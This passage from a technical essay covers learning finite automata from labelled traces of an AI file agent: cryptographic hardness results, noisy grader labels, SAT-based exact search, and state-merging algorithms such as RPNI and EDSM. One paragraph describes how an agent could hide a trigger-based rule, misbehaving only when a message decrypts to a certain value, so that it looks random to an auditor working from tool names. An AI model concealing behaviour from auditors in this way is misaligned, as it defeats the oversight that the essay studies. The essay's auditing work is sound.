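An auditor who only wanted predictions could accept a neural network or any other program in place of a DFA, and the NP-hardness of finding a minimum consistent DFA doesn't rule out learning such a predictor efficiently. But Kearns and Valiant prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient learner can predict the labels of every DFA on every distribution even slightly better than chance. This worst-case result covers any predictor that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. "Slightly" means an advantage over one half that shrinks no faster than one over some polynomial in the length of the trace.

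The proof turns codebreaking into a learning problem. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can efficiently decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore produce any number of labelled examples by choosing a number x, encrypting it, and labelling the result with the last binary digit of x. The secret key provides a compact rule for these labels, but a learner that found any accurate rule, compact or not, could use it to decrypt messages without the key.

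In a toy example of the RSA system, the public key is 33 and 3, and encrypting x means taking the remainder of x³ after division by 33. For x = 4, this gives 64 − 33 = 31, and the label is 0 because 4 is even. The secret key is the exponent 7, since 31⁷ leaves the remainder 4. To make the secret rule as simple as possible, Kearns and Valiant include in each example the remainders from repeated squaring, here 31, 4, 16 and so on. Because 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, the key holder only has to multiply the first three, and 31 × 4 × 16 = 1,984 leaves the remainder 4.

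A logical formula of moderate size can do this multiplication, and Pitt and Warmuth had shown that an efficient learner for DFAs would yield an efficient learner for such formulas. Even a weak learner would be enough to break RSA, because Alexi and colleagues had proved that anyone who can guess the last digit of x slightly better than chance can recover all of x.

The theorem rests on the difficulty of three problems:

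- recovering x from its RSA encryption without the secret key;
- deciding whether a number is a *quadratic residue*, the remainder of some perfect square after division by N, when N is a product of two unknown primes and a simple known test doesn't settle the matter;
- factoring *Blum integers*, which are products of two primes that each leave the remainder 3 after division by 4, such as 21 = 3 × 7.

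An efficient DFA learner would solve all three problems, so the theorem holds if any one of them is hard. A fast factoring algorithm would make all three easy. P ≠ NP would be a safer assumption than the hardness of any of these problems, but Chalermsook and colleagues cite work by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao suggesting that the usual ways of deriving hardness from NP-hard problems will not give a result about learners whose hypotheses can take any form.

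AI systems found new attacks on cryptography in 2026, but no published result overturns these assumptions. The lattice results that Anthropic published on 30 November concern a different family of problems. Two days later ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but they did not name an algorithm. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's guidance that the weakness lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, whose security does not depend on factoring. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move to newer methods.

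SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. The theorem does not require so strong a claim, because better methods and more computing power can factor larger and larger numbers without solving the problem in polynomial time. The undisclosed findings leave some doubt. Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that received a briefing, advises people to assume that RSA is affected. Even a practical attack on today's RSA keys would refute the theorem's assumption only if its running time grew polynomially with key length. A large quantum computer could factor in polynomial time, so the theorem concerns learners on ordinary computers. Daniely and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2014 from a non-cryptographic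 assumption about problems that are hard on average.

Kearns and Valiant's hardness result concerns learners that must succeed on every distribution, and that condition gives an auditor far more room to succeed than any doubt about RSA does. The proof uses distributions of encrypted numbers. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, its encoding makes each example about 4.2 million bits long, even before the step that turns the secret rule into an automaton. A learner could fail on such examples and still do well on traces from an agent that lists folders and deletes files. Someone could still build an agent that hides its rule, for instance by misbehaving only when a message decrypts to a certain value. If an auditor then reduced the traces to tool names, they would lose the bits needed to express that rule, and the misbehaviour would look random.

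The proof also requires automata that grow with the length of the key. For three states and three symbols, an efficient, proper PAC learner works for every distribution. It draws 300 traces, tries all 157,464 machines, and keeps one that fits. For ten states and 20 symbols, 9,400 traces still suffice, but trying every machine is infeasible.

### When some labels are wrong

So far every label has been correct. Now suppose that a grader, human or model, marks ooocd as bad, although this is the run in which the user agreed to the deletion. With od also in the sample, there are ten traces:

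- good: o, cd, ocd, cdcd
- bad: d, dd, dcd, cdd, od, ooocd

Three states are no longer enough. As before, ε, c and d must lead to three different states, so in a three-state machine o must lead to the same state as one of them. That can't be d's state, because o is good and d is bad, or c's, because od is bad and cd is good. So o must lead back to the start state. Then ooo leads there too, and the machine must give ooocd the same label as cd. But the sample labels ooocd bad and cd good.

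With the one wrong label included, the smallest consistent automata have four states, and every one of them misclassifies another very short trace. The trace o has to take the fourth state, separate from those of ε, c and d. The trace oo can't share a state with ε or o, because ooocd would then end in the same state as ocd, which is good. It must therefore share one with c or d. If oo shares a state with d, the automaton rejects oo, a harmless run of two ordinary steps. If oo shares a state with c, the automaton accepts ood, an unconfirmed deletion.

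Exact consistency becomes a poor aim as samples grow. If a grader errs on 2 percent of traces, independently each time, a sample of 300 has six wrong labels on average, and the chance that it has none is about 0.2 percent. A better aim is to fix the number of states and look for the DFA with the *fewest disagreements* with the sample. For the ten traces above, the results are:

| States allowed | Fewest disagreements | A machine that achieves this |
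|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | rejects everything |
| 2 | 2 | accepts if the number of c's and d's together is even |
| 3 | 1 | the true rule |
| 4 | 0 | treats a second o in a row as a violation, unless a confirmation is outstanding |

The true rule is in the third row, but the column of disagreements does not identify it. The auditor could compare the four machines on fresh traces. The trace dd would show that the two-state machine is wrong, because it accepts dd, and oo would show that the four-state machine is wrong.

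Finding the fewest disagreements possible with n states is also NP-hard, because a consistent n-state DFA exists exactly when that minimum is zero. For the same reason, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the minimum unless P = NP, since any multiple of zero is still zero. This argument doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that always exceeds the minimum by at most 1 percent of the sample size, but such an algorithm would break RSA by finding a good predictor from a large sample of encrypted numbers. If the numbers of states and symbols are fixed, trying every DFA and counting its disagreements still takes polynomial time.

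Learning from noisy labels also takes more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a DFA's disagreement rate on a sample of m traces differs from its true rate by more than γ with probability at most 2e^(−2mγ²). Summing this bound over all machines in the class H gives m ≥ (1/(2γ²))(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)). For three states and three symbols, with γ = δ = 0.05, that is about 3,100 traces instead of 300. The machine with the fewest disagreements is then at most ten percentage points worse than the best machine in the class.

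If the grader's mistakes are random, that best machine is also the most accurate one. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η < 1/2, independently of the trace. A rule with true error rate e then disagrees with a share η + (1 − 2η)e of the labels, so the rule with the lowest e also has the fewest disagreements. With η = 0.1, a perfect rule disagrees with 10 percent of labels and a rule with 5 percent error disagrees with 14 percent.

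Systematic mistakes are worse. If the grader checks only the final state, and so passes od every time, the rival machine fits the labels better than the true rule does. More labels from the same grader would strengthen the evidence for the rival, so the auditor would learn an accurate description of the grader instead of the true rule.

Some recent methods replace exact agreement with statistical tests or explicit tolerances. In *PAC learning PDFA from data streams*, Baumgartner and Verwer (2026) learn probabilistic automata, which assign each trace a probability instead of a verdict. Their algorithm starts from a prefix tree and merges two states if traces continue from both in similar proportions, allowing for chance variation. With its error setting at 0.05 and 100 traces through each state, it blocks a merger only if the proportions of some continuation differ by more than 27 percentage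 points. With 10,000 traces through each, the limit is 2.7 points. The method addresses random variation in the traces, not wrong labels. But if each trace's verdict were added as a final symbol, a single wrong verdict would rarely block a merger between states that many traces pass through.

Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, study how to learn temporal logic formulas, rather than automata, when some labels may be wrong. Earlier work fixed the share of traces that a formula could misclassify and looked for the smallest formula within that limit. For the ten traces in the table, the smallest automaton within a 15 percent tolerance has three states. At 25 percent, it has two states and accepts two unconfirmed deletions in a row. To choose a tolerance, the auditor therefore needs to estimate how often the grader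 errs, for example by having part of the sample graded twice.

Fahim and colleagues also tolerate errors in the traces themselves. They group each recorded trace with all the traces that differ from it in at most a set number of recorded facts, and a formula fits the group if it correctly classifies at least one member. An optimisation program then searches for the smallest formula that fits enough groups. In their experiments, when the traces were uncertain, this method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did.

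Suppose the file agent's log records at each step whether the user confirmed (c) and whether the agent deleted (d), with o meaning neither. If the user confirmed by phone and this was not logged, a good run would appear as od. Exact consistency would force every rule to accept od. With a tolerance of one fact, a rule need only accept some trace that differs from od by at most one fact. The true rule accepts cd, so it fits. The same tolerance weakens the evidence against wrong rules. If od is in the sample as a bad trace, a rule need only reject one of these traces. The rival machine rejects dd, which is among them, so od no longer excludes that machine.

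## Exact search with SAT solvers

Premise 3 is that nobody can solve an NP-hard problem efficiently on the instances that arise in practice. The most direct test is to run an exact search program on the minimum consistent DFA problem and see how large an automaton it can find. In the mid-1990s, Oliveira and Edwards gave two such programs an hour each on 575 random samples (*Limits of Exact Algorithms For Inference of Minimum Size Finite State Machines*). The programs had difficulty when the smallest machine had around 13 to 15 states. Oliveira and Edwards left open whether problems of that size are intrinsically very difficult or other algorithms would do better.

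SAT solvers, which were written for a different NP-hard problem, gave better results. That problem, *Boolean satisfiability* (SAT), is the general form of 3-SAT, with clauses of any length. It is NP-complete, so translating a problem into it removes none of the worst-case difficulty. But programmers have spent decades improving SAT solvers. A modern solver tries a value for a variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the cause as a new clause, which keeps it from trying the same failed combination again. *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata* (Heule and Verwer, 2009) gives a compact translation of the DFA problem into SAT, and later exact tools build on it.

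### From prefix tree to formula

The method starts from the prefix tree and a number n. It gives each tree state one of n colours, and tree states of the same colour become a single state of the DFA. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, list three kinds of true-or-false variable. For the file agent, with 13 tree states, three symbols and n = 3, they are:

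- "tree state v has colour i": 13 × 3 = 39 variables
- "symbol a leads from colour i to colour j": 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 variables
- "colour i accepts": 3 variables

That makes 69 variables. The clauses then force the colouring to describe a consistent DFA:

| Condition | Clauses at n = 3 |
|---|---|
| Each tree state has exactly one colour | 52 |
| Each colour has exactly one arrow for each symbol | 36 |
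| The arrows between colours match the arrows of the tree | 216 |
| Colours of good traces accept, and colours of bad traces reject | 24 |

For instance, one of the 216 clauses requires that if c has colour 2 and cd has colour 1, then the symbol d leads from colour 2 to colour 1.

With n = 2, the formula has only 40 variables and is unsatisfiable, because ε, c and d must lead to three different states and only two colours are available.

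At n = 3 the solver finds a solution. One such solution gives colour 1 to ε, o, cd, ocd and cdcd, colour 2 to c, oc and cdc, and colour 3 to the other five tree states. The colours correspond, in order, to the true rule's states "unconfirmed", "confirmed" and "violated". In general, the program finds a smallest automaton by raising n until the formula has a solution. *Grammatical Inference as a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Problem* (2017) explains that a solution at n and the absence of one at n − 1 together prove that n is minimal.

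### Savings

The solver can start above n = 1. Heule and Verwer join two tree states by an edge whenever merging them would force a good trace and a bad trace into the same state. A *clique* is a set of tree states in which every pair has an edge. Its members all need different colours, so its size is a lower bound on n. Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, but a fast approximate method is enough, since any clique gives a valid bound. In the file agent's tree, ε, c and d form a clique of three, so the search can start at n = 3 and skip the failure at n = 2.

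The solver can also repeat work because the colours are interchangeable. The 180 three-state machines that fit the file agent's sample correspond to 1,080 solutions of the formula, because each machine appears once for every way of numbering its three states. With ten states, each machine appears up to 3,628,800 times. This repetition matters most when no solution exists, since the solver may have to rule out the same machine under many numberings. Heule and Verwer fix the colours of the clique in advance, which reduces the file agent's 1,080 solutions to 180. But if the clique is smaller than n, the remaining colours are still interchangeable.

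Ulyantsev and colleagues remove all the duplicates. Their extra clauses require the states to be numbered in the order a *breadth-first* walk first reaches them, beginning with the start state, then the states one arrow away in alphabetical order of the symbols, and so on. For the file agent, the start state is 1, the state after c is 2 and the state after d is 3. On random samples from 13-state automata, this cut the average solving time from 1,146 seconds to 196. With 14 or more states, the version with fixed clique colours solved fewer than half of the samples within an hour.

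*DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) shrinks the prefix tree before the translation. It merges two tree states only if their arrows lead to the same states and they have the same label or are both unlabelled. The merged structure still records exactly the verdicts in the sample, so merging rules out no automaton that fits the sample. The file agent's 13 tree states become nine: the three bad traces dd, dcd and cdd share one state, the good traces ocd and cdcd share another, and oc and cdc share a third. On random samples from ten-state automata, merging reduced the average from 1,349 states to 461. A merged state can stand for several traces that end in different states of the final DFA, so the program has to drop the clauses that allow each state only one colour.

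### How large an automaton the solvers can find

Dell'Erba and colleagues generated 100 random samples for each number of states N. Each sample had 50 · N traces over two symbols, labelled by a random N-state automaton. They compared two variants of DFAMiner with DFA-Inductor, a tool based on the work of Ulyantsev and colleagues. One variant merges all the traces into a single structure, and the other keeps good and bad traces apart. Each program had 1,200 seconds per sample.

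| States | DFA-Inductor | DFAMiner, single structure | DFAMiner, good and bad apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 13 | 74% | 97% | 99% |
| 14 | 19% | 69% | 76% |
| 15 | 6% | 34% | 37% |
| 16 | 1% | 5% | 4% |

The percentages are the shares of samples solved within the limit. DFAMiner's average time was about 17 seconds at ten states and roughly tripled with each additional state. At that rate, a computer ten times faster could handle about two more states in the same time.

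Results on another benchmark look much better. Oliveira and Silva's collection has 95 samples for each size from 4 to 23 states, also over two symbols. Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, report that Heule and Verwer had solved every sample from 4 to 21 states within 200 seconds. Heule and Verwer thus handled more states in a sixth of the time, on older computers.

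The main reason is probably that the Oliveira–Silva samples are fully labelled. Each consists of 20 random strings of length 30 and all their prefixes, so its prefix tree has at most 601 states, every one with a label. DFAMiner's samples from 16-state automata have prefix trees of about 2,200 states, of which at most 800 have labels. A solver that guesses wrongly reaches a contradiction sooner when every state is labelled. This is consistent with the earlier result that the problem stays NP-hard for prefix-closed samples, which concerns specially constructed samples. Heuristic merging may also have helped Heule and Verwer's method. According to Ulyantsev and colleagues, it merged some states heuristically before calling the solver, which shrinks the search but gives up the guarantee of a smallest automaton.

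Samples that look similar can differ a good deal in difficulty. Ulyantsev and colleagues also used 50 traces per state over two symbols, and they solved at least half of the samples at 20 states within an hour each. Trace length may account for some of the gap, but they don't report theirs. *Regular Model Checking Revisited (Technical Report)* (2020) puts the typical limit of SAT-based learning at 10 to 20 states, which seems a fair summary.

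So premise 3 is false as a general statement about NP-hard problems. SAT solvers find provably smallest automata of up to a dozen states or more for random samples, which aren't constructed to be easy. A rule that an auditor can read in a minute would rarely have more than ten states.

### Why agent traces may be harder

The benchmarks use two symbols, fairly short traces and perfect labels, whereas agent traces have larger alphabets, can run much longer and may have wrong labels. A larger alphabet by itself adds little to the formula. Ten states and 20 symbols require only 2,000 variables for arrows. But the automaton also has 200 arrows, and the labels do not constrain an arrow that no trace uses.

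Longer traces enlarge the formula far more. A thousand runs of 50 steps each can give a prefix tree of 50,001 states. For a ten-state automaton, the formula would then have half a million variables and about 12 million clauses. *Chaining Heuristic and Exact Methods for DFA Identification* (Chirov, 2025) describes this problem in the STAMINA competition, where some samples gave formulas with millions of clauses that solvers couldn't handle. The competition's traces came from random automata designed to resemble software, with about 50 states and alphabets of up to 50 symbols. The winning program first shrank the tree by state merging, a heuristic, and used the solver only on what was left.

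But real traces may compress better than random ones. Dell'Erba and colleagues also applied DFAMiner to *parity games*, two-player games on graphs that are important in software verification. For sequences of length ten over six symbols, the prefix tree had 20.7 million states and the merged structure only 2,533. With a formula adapted to these games, they found a nine-state automaton for a sample of 43 billion sequences. An agent that repeats the same routines might produce similarly repetitive traces, but that depends heavily on how the transcripts are abstracted.

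Wrong labels are the most serious obstacle. Ulyantsev and colleagues adapted the formula so that the solver may overrule up to K labels. For the ten traces that include the grader's mistake about ooocd, setting K = 1 makes three states sufficient again. But the solver no longer knows which tree states are incompatible, so it loses the clique, and it has to consider many possible sets of wrong labels. In one experiment, they took samples from automata with one state more than the solver was allowed, and measured how long it took to prove that no automaton of the allowed size existed:

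| States allowed | Up to 1% of labels wrong | Up to 2% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 s | 46 s |
| 6 | 110 s | 582 s |
| 7 | 995 s | most samples unsolved after 1,800 s |

At seven states, a 2 percent error rate means seven wrong labels out of 350. That rate would be good for a grader, but it already lowers the limit of exact search from the teens to six or seven states. When an automaton of the allowed size existed and more than 4 percent of the labels were wrong, an evolutionary algorithm, which improves candidate automata by random changes, clearly outperformed the solver. But the evolutionary algorithm can't prove that no such automaton exists.

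An auditor can offset some of this by telling the solver what they already know about the rule. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) searches for the smallest automata that fit the traces of agents that learn by trial and error. The method keeps only the facts that could matter to the rule, which leaves six symbols in one task and two in another. The user can also declare that a symbol never changes the state. The program then deletes that symbol from the traces and afterwards adds it to the automaton as an arrow from each state to itself.

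For the file agent, declaring o irrelevant shrinks the prefix tree from 13 states to 10 and the number of three-state solutions from 180 to 18. Dell'Erba and colleagues' formula for parity games contains another useful constraint, a single final state that the automaton never leaves. If the auditor requires violations to be permanent in the same way, and every other state to accept, three solutions remain. They differ only in the effect of a second confirmation in a row, and labelling the trace ccd as good leaves only the true rule. The constraints are only as reliable as the auditor's knowledge. If some event recorded as o did matter, no automaton found this way could reveal it.

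### Several small automata instead of one

Suppose the file agent had five risky tools, each needing its own confirmation. Five three-state automata, with 15 states in total, would express the five rules. A single automaton would need 33 states, one for each of the 32 combinations of outstanding confirmations and one for violations. An automaton of that size is too large for exact search on most samples and is hard to read.

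*Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) extended the SAT translation to search for several automata at once, with a chosen number of states for each. Every automaton must accept every good trace, and each bad trace must be rejected by at least one of them.

The formula grows quickly with the number of automata. Meng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, made it smaller by merging states of the prefix tree, much as DFAMiner does. They couldn't merge the states of bad traces, because if two bad traces shared a state, the formula would only require some automaton to reject one of them. In their experiments, such merging did lead the solver to return decompositions inconsistent with the sample. With this restriction, they solved 1,089 of 1,090 samples over four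 symbols when looking for six automata. The earlier method solved 72 and mostly ran out of memory.

Meng and colleagues also let the program choose the number of automata to minimise the total number of states. Given ten minutes per sample, it solved every sample with an alphabet of two or four symbols, 919 of 1,150 with six, 689 of 1,190 with eight, and 783 of 1,210 with ten. Its decompositions had at most ten states in total. The five-tool rule, with 15 states and at least ten symbols, is somewhat beyond that range.

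Better labels would make much of this work unnecessary. The label on a bad trace normally doesn't show which rule the agent broke, so the solver has to divide the violations among the automata, and its division may not match the rules as written. If the grader recorded every rule the agent broke in each trace, the auditor could learn each three-state automaton separately.

### What a proof of minimality is worth

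Heuristics often find an automaton that is small enough, so the auditor may wonder whether an exact search is worthwhile. Laumen and colleagues compared their algorithm with an earlier heuristic method on 27 control programs based on software for lithography machines, each with a known bug. The aim was to find a small automaton that accepts the inputs that trigger the bug and rejects the valid inputs that don't. Their algorithm, which can query the program and uses a solver to build candidate automata, found a smaller automaton than the heuristic in 17 cases, one of equal size in nine, and a larger one in the remaining case. A larger result can happen because the test for accepting a candidate was imperfect. The most striking difference was four states instead of nine, but it was usually about three instead of four, which hardly matters to someone reading the automaton.

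The gain in accuracy is even less certain. Chirov ran state merging on 20 of the STAMINA samples, with and without a SAT solver to complete the automaton. The targets had about 50 states, and the solver removed between one and four states on average, depending on the size of the alphabet. Accuracy on new traces did not improve consistently. A large improvement would have been surprising, because removing three states from a 50-state automaton over ten symbols lowers the Occam bound by only 7 or 8 percent. On one sample, Chirov repeated a run three more times and got scores of 50 to 54 percent instead of the original 44, because the solver doesn't always return the same solution. Radu (2025), in *A theoretical analysis of optimal and heuristic methods for DFA learning*, argues that exact methods don't always need less data, because a standard form of state merging can recover a rule from as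 small a sample as an exact method needs if it happens to make the right choices.

A sample can also have more than one smallest automaton. Ulyantsev and colleagues counted how many of their samples did, ignoring differences in arrows that no trace uses. For ten-state automata, 99 of 100 samples had more than one when each sample contained 50 traces, 43 when it contained 100, and 12 when it contained 250. Counted the same way, the file agent's eight traces have six smallest automata, including both the true rule and the rival that treats o as a confirmation. A solver can list all six, which shows the auditor where the sample is still ambiguous.

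An exact search is in some ways more useful when it fails than when it succeeds. If the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable at n = 10, no ten-state automaton agrees with all the labels. The auditor then knows that a label is wrong, that the abstraction has removed something the verdict depends on, or that the rule needs more than ten states. A heuristic that returns a huge automaton doesn't establish this, because a compact rule may still exist.

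## Polynomial-time learning from informative samples and queries

Exact search uses only the labels in the given sample, and much of its computation comes from the labels that are missing. Some samples are informative enough that a simple greedy method finds the smallest automaton in polynomial time. An auditor who can ask for more labels can turn an uninformative sample into an informative one. So premise 3 depends on how informative the traces are as well as on the size of the rule.

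### Complete samples

Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm works on *uniformly complete* samples, which label every trace up to some length. For the file agent, the 40 traces of at most three symbols would determine the rule. *Learning DFA from Simple Examples* (Parekh and Honavar, 2001) gives 2N − 1 symbols as the longest trace a learner needs for a rule with N states. For a rule with ten states and an alphabet of 20 symbols, a uniformly complete sample up to that length would contain about 5.5 × 10^24 traces.

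Dumitru and colleagues list two weaker conditions that also make the problem easy. In 2016 Vázquez de Parga and colleagues proved that Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm still works on samples that are only "reasonably complete". In 2020 Zhang introduced *semantic completeness*, a still weaker condition, and proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when samples are both semantically complete and prefix-closed. For prefix-closed samples in general, the problem is as hard as graph colouring.

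An auditor can check a sample for uniform completeness without knowing the rule. But an agent's log will almost never have it, because agents don't produce every possible sequence of steps.

### RPNI on the file agent's traces

*Regular positive and negative inference* (RPNI), which Oncina and García published in 1992, can manage with far fewer traces. It is a greedy form of state merging. von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, describe a version that starts from the labelled prefix tree and colours its states. Red states are ones that the algorithm has found to be distinct, and at first only ε is red. Blue states are one arrow away from a red state. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

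1. Take the first blue state, with shorter traces before longer ones and traces of equal length in alphabetical order.
2. Try to merge it with each red state in turn. If two merged states both have an arrow for the same symbol, merge the states that those arrows lead to as well.
3. Keep the first merger that doesn't put a good trace and a bad one in the same state. If every merger does, colour the blue state red.

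The algorithm stops when no blue states remain. On the file agent's eight traces, the run goes as follows:

| Blue state | Merger tried | Labels that meet | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | with ε | cd good, d bad | conflict, so c becomes red |
| d | with ε | dcd bad, cd good | conflict |
| d | with c | dd bad, cd good | conflict, so d becomes red |
| o | with ε | ocd and cd both good | merged |
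| cd | with ε | cd, cdcd and o all good; cdd and d both bad | merged |
| dc | with ε | dcd and d both bad | merged |
| dd | with ε | dd bad, o good | conflict |
| dd | with c | none, because c has no label | merged |

RPNI never backtracks, so it needed only eight attempts. The result has three states, named here after the first trace that reaches each one:

| State | on c | on d | on o | Verdict |
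|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε (start) | c | d | ε | good |
| c | – | ε | – | bad |
| d | ε | c | – | bad |

This machine agrees with all eight labels, and no consistent DFA is smaller, but it is a poor rule. It accepts dc, in which the user confirms only after the deletion, and ddd, three unconfirmed deletions in a row. It rejects c, a harmless run in which the user confirms and nothing happens. These errors come from merging dc with ε, which only one pair of labels supported, and dd with c, which none supported.

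The details of the algorithm matter when the sample contains so little information. Parekh and Honavar describe a version that builds the tree from the good traces alone and uses the bad ones only to prevent mergers. On the same eight traces, it would correctly reject dc and ddd but also reject c and cod.

### Characteristic samples

A sample is *characteristic* of a rule, for a given learner, if the learner returns that rule from the sample and from every sample that contains it and agrees with the rule. This definition, from Angluin and Fisman's *Constructing Concise Characteristic Samples for Acceptors of Omega Regular Languages* (2024), means that adding correctly labelled examples to the sample cannot change the rule the learner returns.

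The file agent's eight traces aren't characteristic, but five more make them so for the labelled-tree version of RPNI:

- good: c, ccd, cod
- bad: dc, do

The label on c stops dd from merging with c, and the label on dc stops it from merging with ε. The other three traces use arrows that the first eight did not, and their labels lead RPNI to connect those arrows to the right states. RPNI then returns the true rule.

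The 13 traces also fit the rival machine, which treats o as a confirmation. RPNI returns the true rule because it first tries to merge o with the start state, and no trace in the sample rules out that merge. If the rival were the true rule, a characteristic sample for it would have to include a trace on which the two rules differ, such as od with the label "good". An auditor therefore can't tell from the sample alone whether it is characteristic of the true rule.

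Characteristic samples are small compared with complete ones. For an automaton with N states and k symbols, Parekh and Honavar's construction gives at most N²(k + 1) + Nk good traces and N²(k + 1) − N bad ones, with no trace longer than 2N − 1 symbols. For ten states and 20 symbols, that is at most 4,390 traces of up to 19 symbols. RPNI's running time is at most proportional to (P + M) · P², where P and M are the total numbers of symbols in the good and bad traces.

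This guarantee doesn't contradict NP-hardness. RPNI returns a consistent DFA in polynomial time from any sample, but that DFA is guaranteed to be the smallest only if the sample contains a characteristic set. The graph-colouring samples in the hardness proofs need not contain such a set.

Whether an auditor will have a characteristic sample depends on where the traces come from. Parekh and Honavar prove that random sampling supplies one efficiently if traces with shorter descriptions, as given by someone who knows the rule, are more likely to be drawn. The traces in their construction all have short descriptions, such as "the first trace that separates state 2 from state 5". This assumption is reasonable for examples from a helpful teacher, but not for the log of an agent that usually behaves well, which will contain hundreds of traces like ooocd and perhaps none like dc or do.

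If a monitor had recorded a verdict after each step of the original eight runs, the sample would also label ε, c, oc and cdc as good and dc as bad. RPNI would then correctly infer every arrow that the eight runs use. Three arrows would remain unknown, because no run has two confirmations in a row, an o straight after a confirmation or an o straight after a violation.

### Merging by weight of evidence

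An early wrong merger constrains all later ones, so it can lead to more errors. *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998) describes Price's remedy, *evidence-driven state merging* (EDSM), which scores each possible merger by the number of labels that test it. If a group of merged states contains several labels that agree, each one after the first adds a point. Conflicting labels rule out the merger. A label that is merged only with unlabelled states adds nothing, because it couldn't have revealed a mistake.

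For the file agent, c and d again become red, since they conflict with everything before them. The possible mergers then have these scores:

| Blue state | with ε | with c | with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | 1 | 0 | conflict |
| cd | 2 | conflict | conflict |
| dc | 1 | conflict | 1 |
| dd | 0 | 0 | 1 |

EDSM first merges cd with ε because that merger has the highest score. This raises the score for merging o with ε to 2, so that merger comes next. EDSM correctly merges dd with d, which removes the error on ddd. But merging dc with ε and merging it with d each score 1, so the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. The sample contains no evidence favouring either merger, so a better scoring method couldn't settle the choice.

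Price estimated how many label comparisons are enough to trust a learner's mergers, assuming each comparison has an even chance of exposing a wrong one. Learning a 64-state automaton over two symbols takes at most 65 mergers. If each has survived ten comparisons, the probability that all of them are correct is about 93 percent.

The error rate depends heavily on the order of operations. The best policy that Lang and colleagues describe colours every unmergeable blue state red before it merges anything, so that it can pick the highest-scoring merge from many candidates. The median error rate on 100 random problems was 0.4 percent with this policy and 39 percent when they reversed the order.

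### The Abbadingo competition

Lang and Pearlmutter ran the Abbadingo competition in the late 1990s to encourage methods that could handle larger automata and sparser data. They generated random automata over two symbols, with each state equally likely to accept or reject, and used them to label random strings. A problem counted as solved when an entrant correctly labelled at least 99 percent of 1,800 new strings. The server returned only a pass or fail for each entry, so entrants could not tune their methods against the test.

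The table gives the number of labelled strings in each problem and the outcome. The problems in the first column were for practice, since Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm could already solve them.

| Approximate states | Practice | Dense | Medium | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,456 | 3,478, solved | 2,499, solved | 1,521, solved |
| 128 | 13,894 | 10,723, solved | 7,553, solved | 4,382, unsolved |
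| 256 | 36,992 | 28,413, solved | 19,834, solved | 11,255, unsolved |
| 512 | 115,000 | 87,500, solved | 60,000, solved | 32,500, unsolved |

Hugues Juillé solved four of the smaller problems with a computationally intensive parallel search. Price's EDSM then quickly solved the remaining problems in the dense and medium columns. According to Abbadingo's *data sets*, the largest solved target had 506 states, and its 60,000 strings were about 1.4 percent of the pool the organisers drew from. Juillé solved the smallest sparse problem by adding a search over EDSM's first few decisions.

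These targets are far larger than the dozen or so states at which SAT solvers begin to struggle, and EDSM found them without unusually rich data. The medium problem with 68 states had about 37 strings per state, compared with 50 in Dell'Erba and colleagues' random samples. But EDSM has an easier task, because it doesn't prove that its automaton is the smallest.

EDSM's accuracy falls sharply when training data is sparse. On new random problems with about 64 states, its median accuracy was 99.6 percent at medium density but 52 percent, barely better than guessing, at the sparse setting. Lack of information doesn't fully explain the drop, since counting the possible automata shows only that at least 542 strings are necessary, and the sparse setting has 1,521. Abbadingo's *Technical Details* therefore suggested treating the contest as a pure search for the smallest consistent DFA, which is the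 NP-hard problem.

Between the two densities, the result depends on luck and small variations. Lang and colleagues generated 1,000 problems with about 64 states and 2,000 strings each. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm solved 26, a fast version of EDSM solved 311, and a slower version that considers more mergers solved 379. Running both versions of EDSM and keeping the smaller automaton solved 423. An auditor can do the same without further labels, since the choice depends only on size.

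State merging is now easy to try. *FlexFringe* (2022) presents a tool that learns probabilistic automata from software traces and uses EDSM's method of choosing candidates. AALpy, the Python library that von Berg and Aichernig extended, runs RPNI in a few lines of code and lets the user supply another scoring rule. Their example of an EDSM score counts merged states instead of label comparisons. The two counts agree if every state has a label, but on a tree with few labels, counting states also raises the score of merges that no label comparison has tested.

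### Random rules, worst cases and agents

Researchers contrasted the hardness theorems with average cases before EDSM. Lang (1992), in *Random DFA's Can Be Approximately Learned from Sparse Uniform Examples*, pointed out that the theorems let an adversary choose both the automaton and the sample. When he chose both at random, simple state merging often produced an approximately correct automaton. A year later, Freund and colleagues proved a related result in which an adversary chooses the transitions and only the states' accept/reject labels are random. Their learner sees one of these labels at every step.

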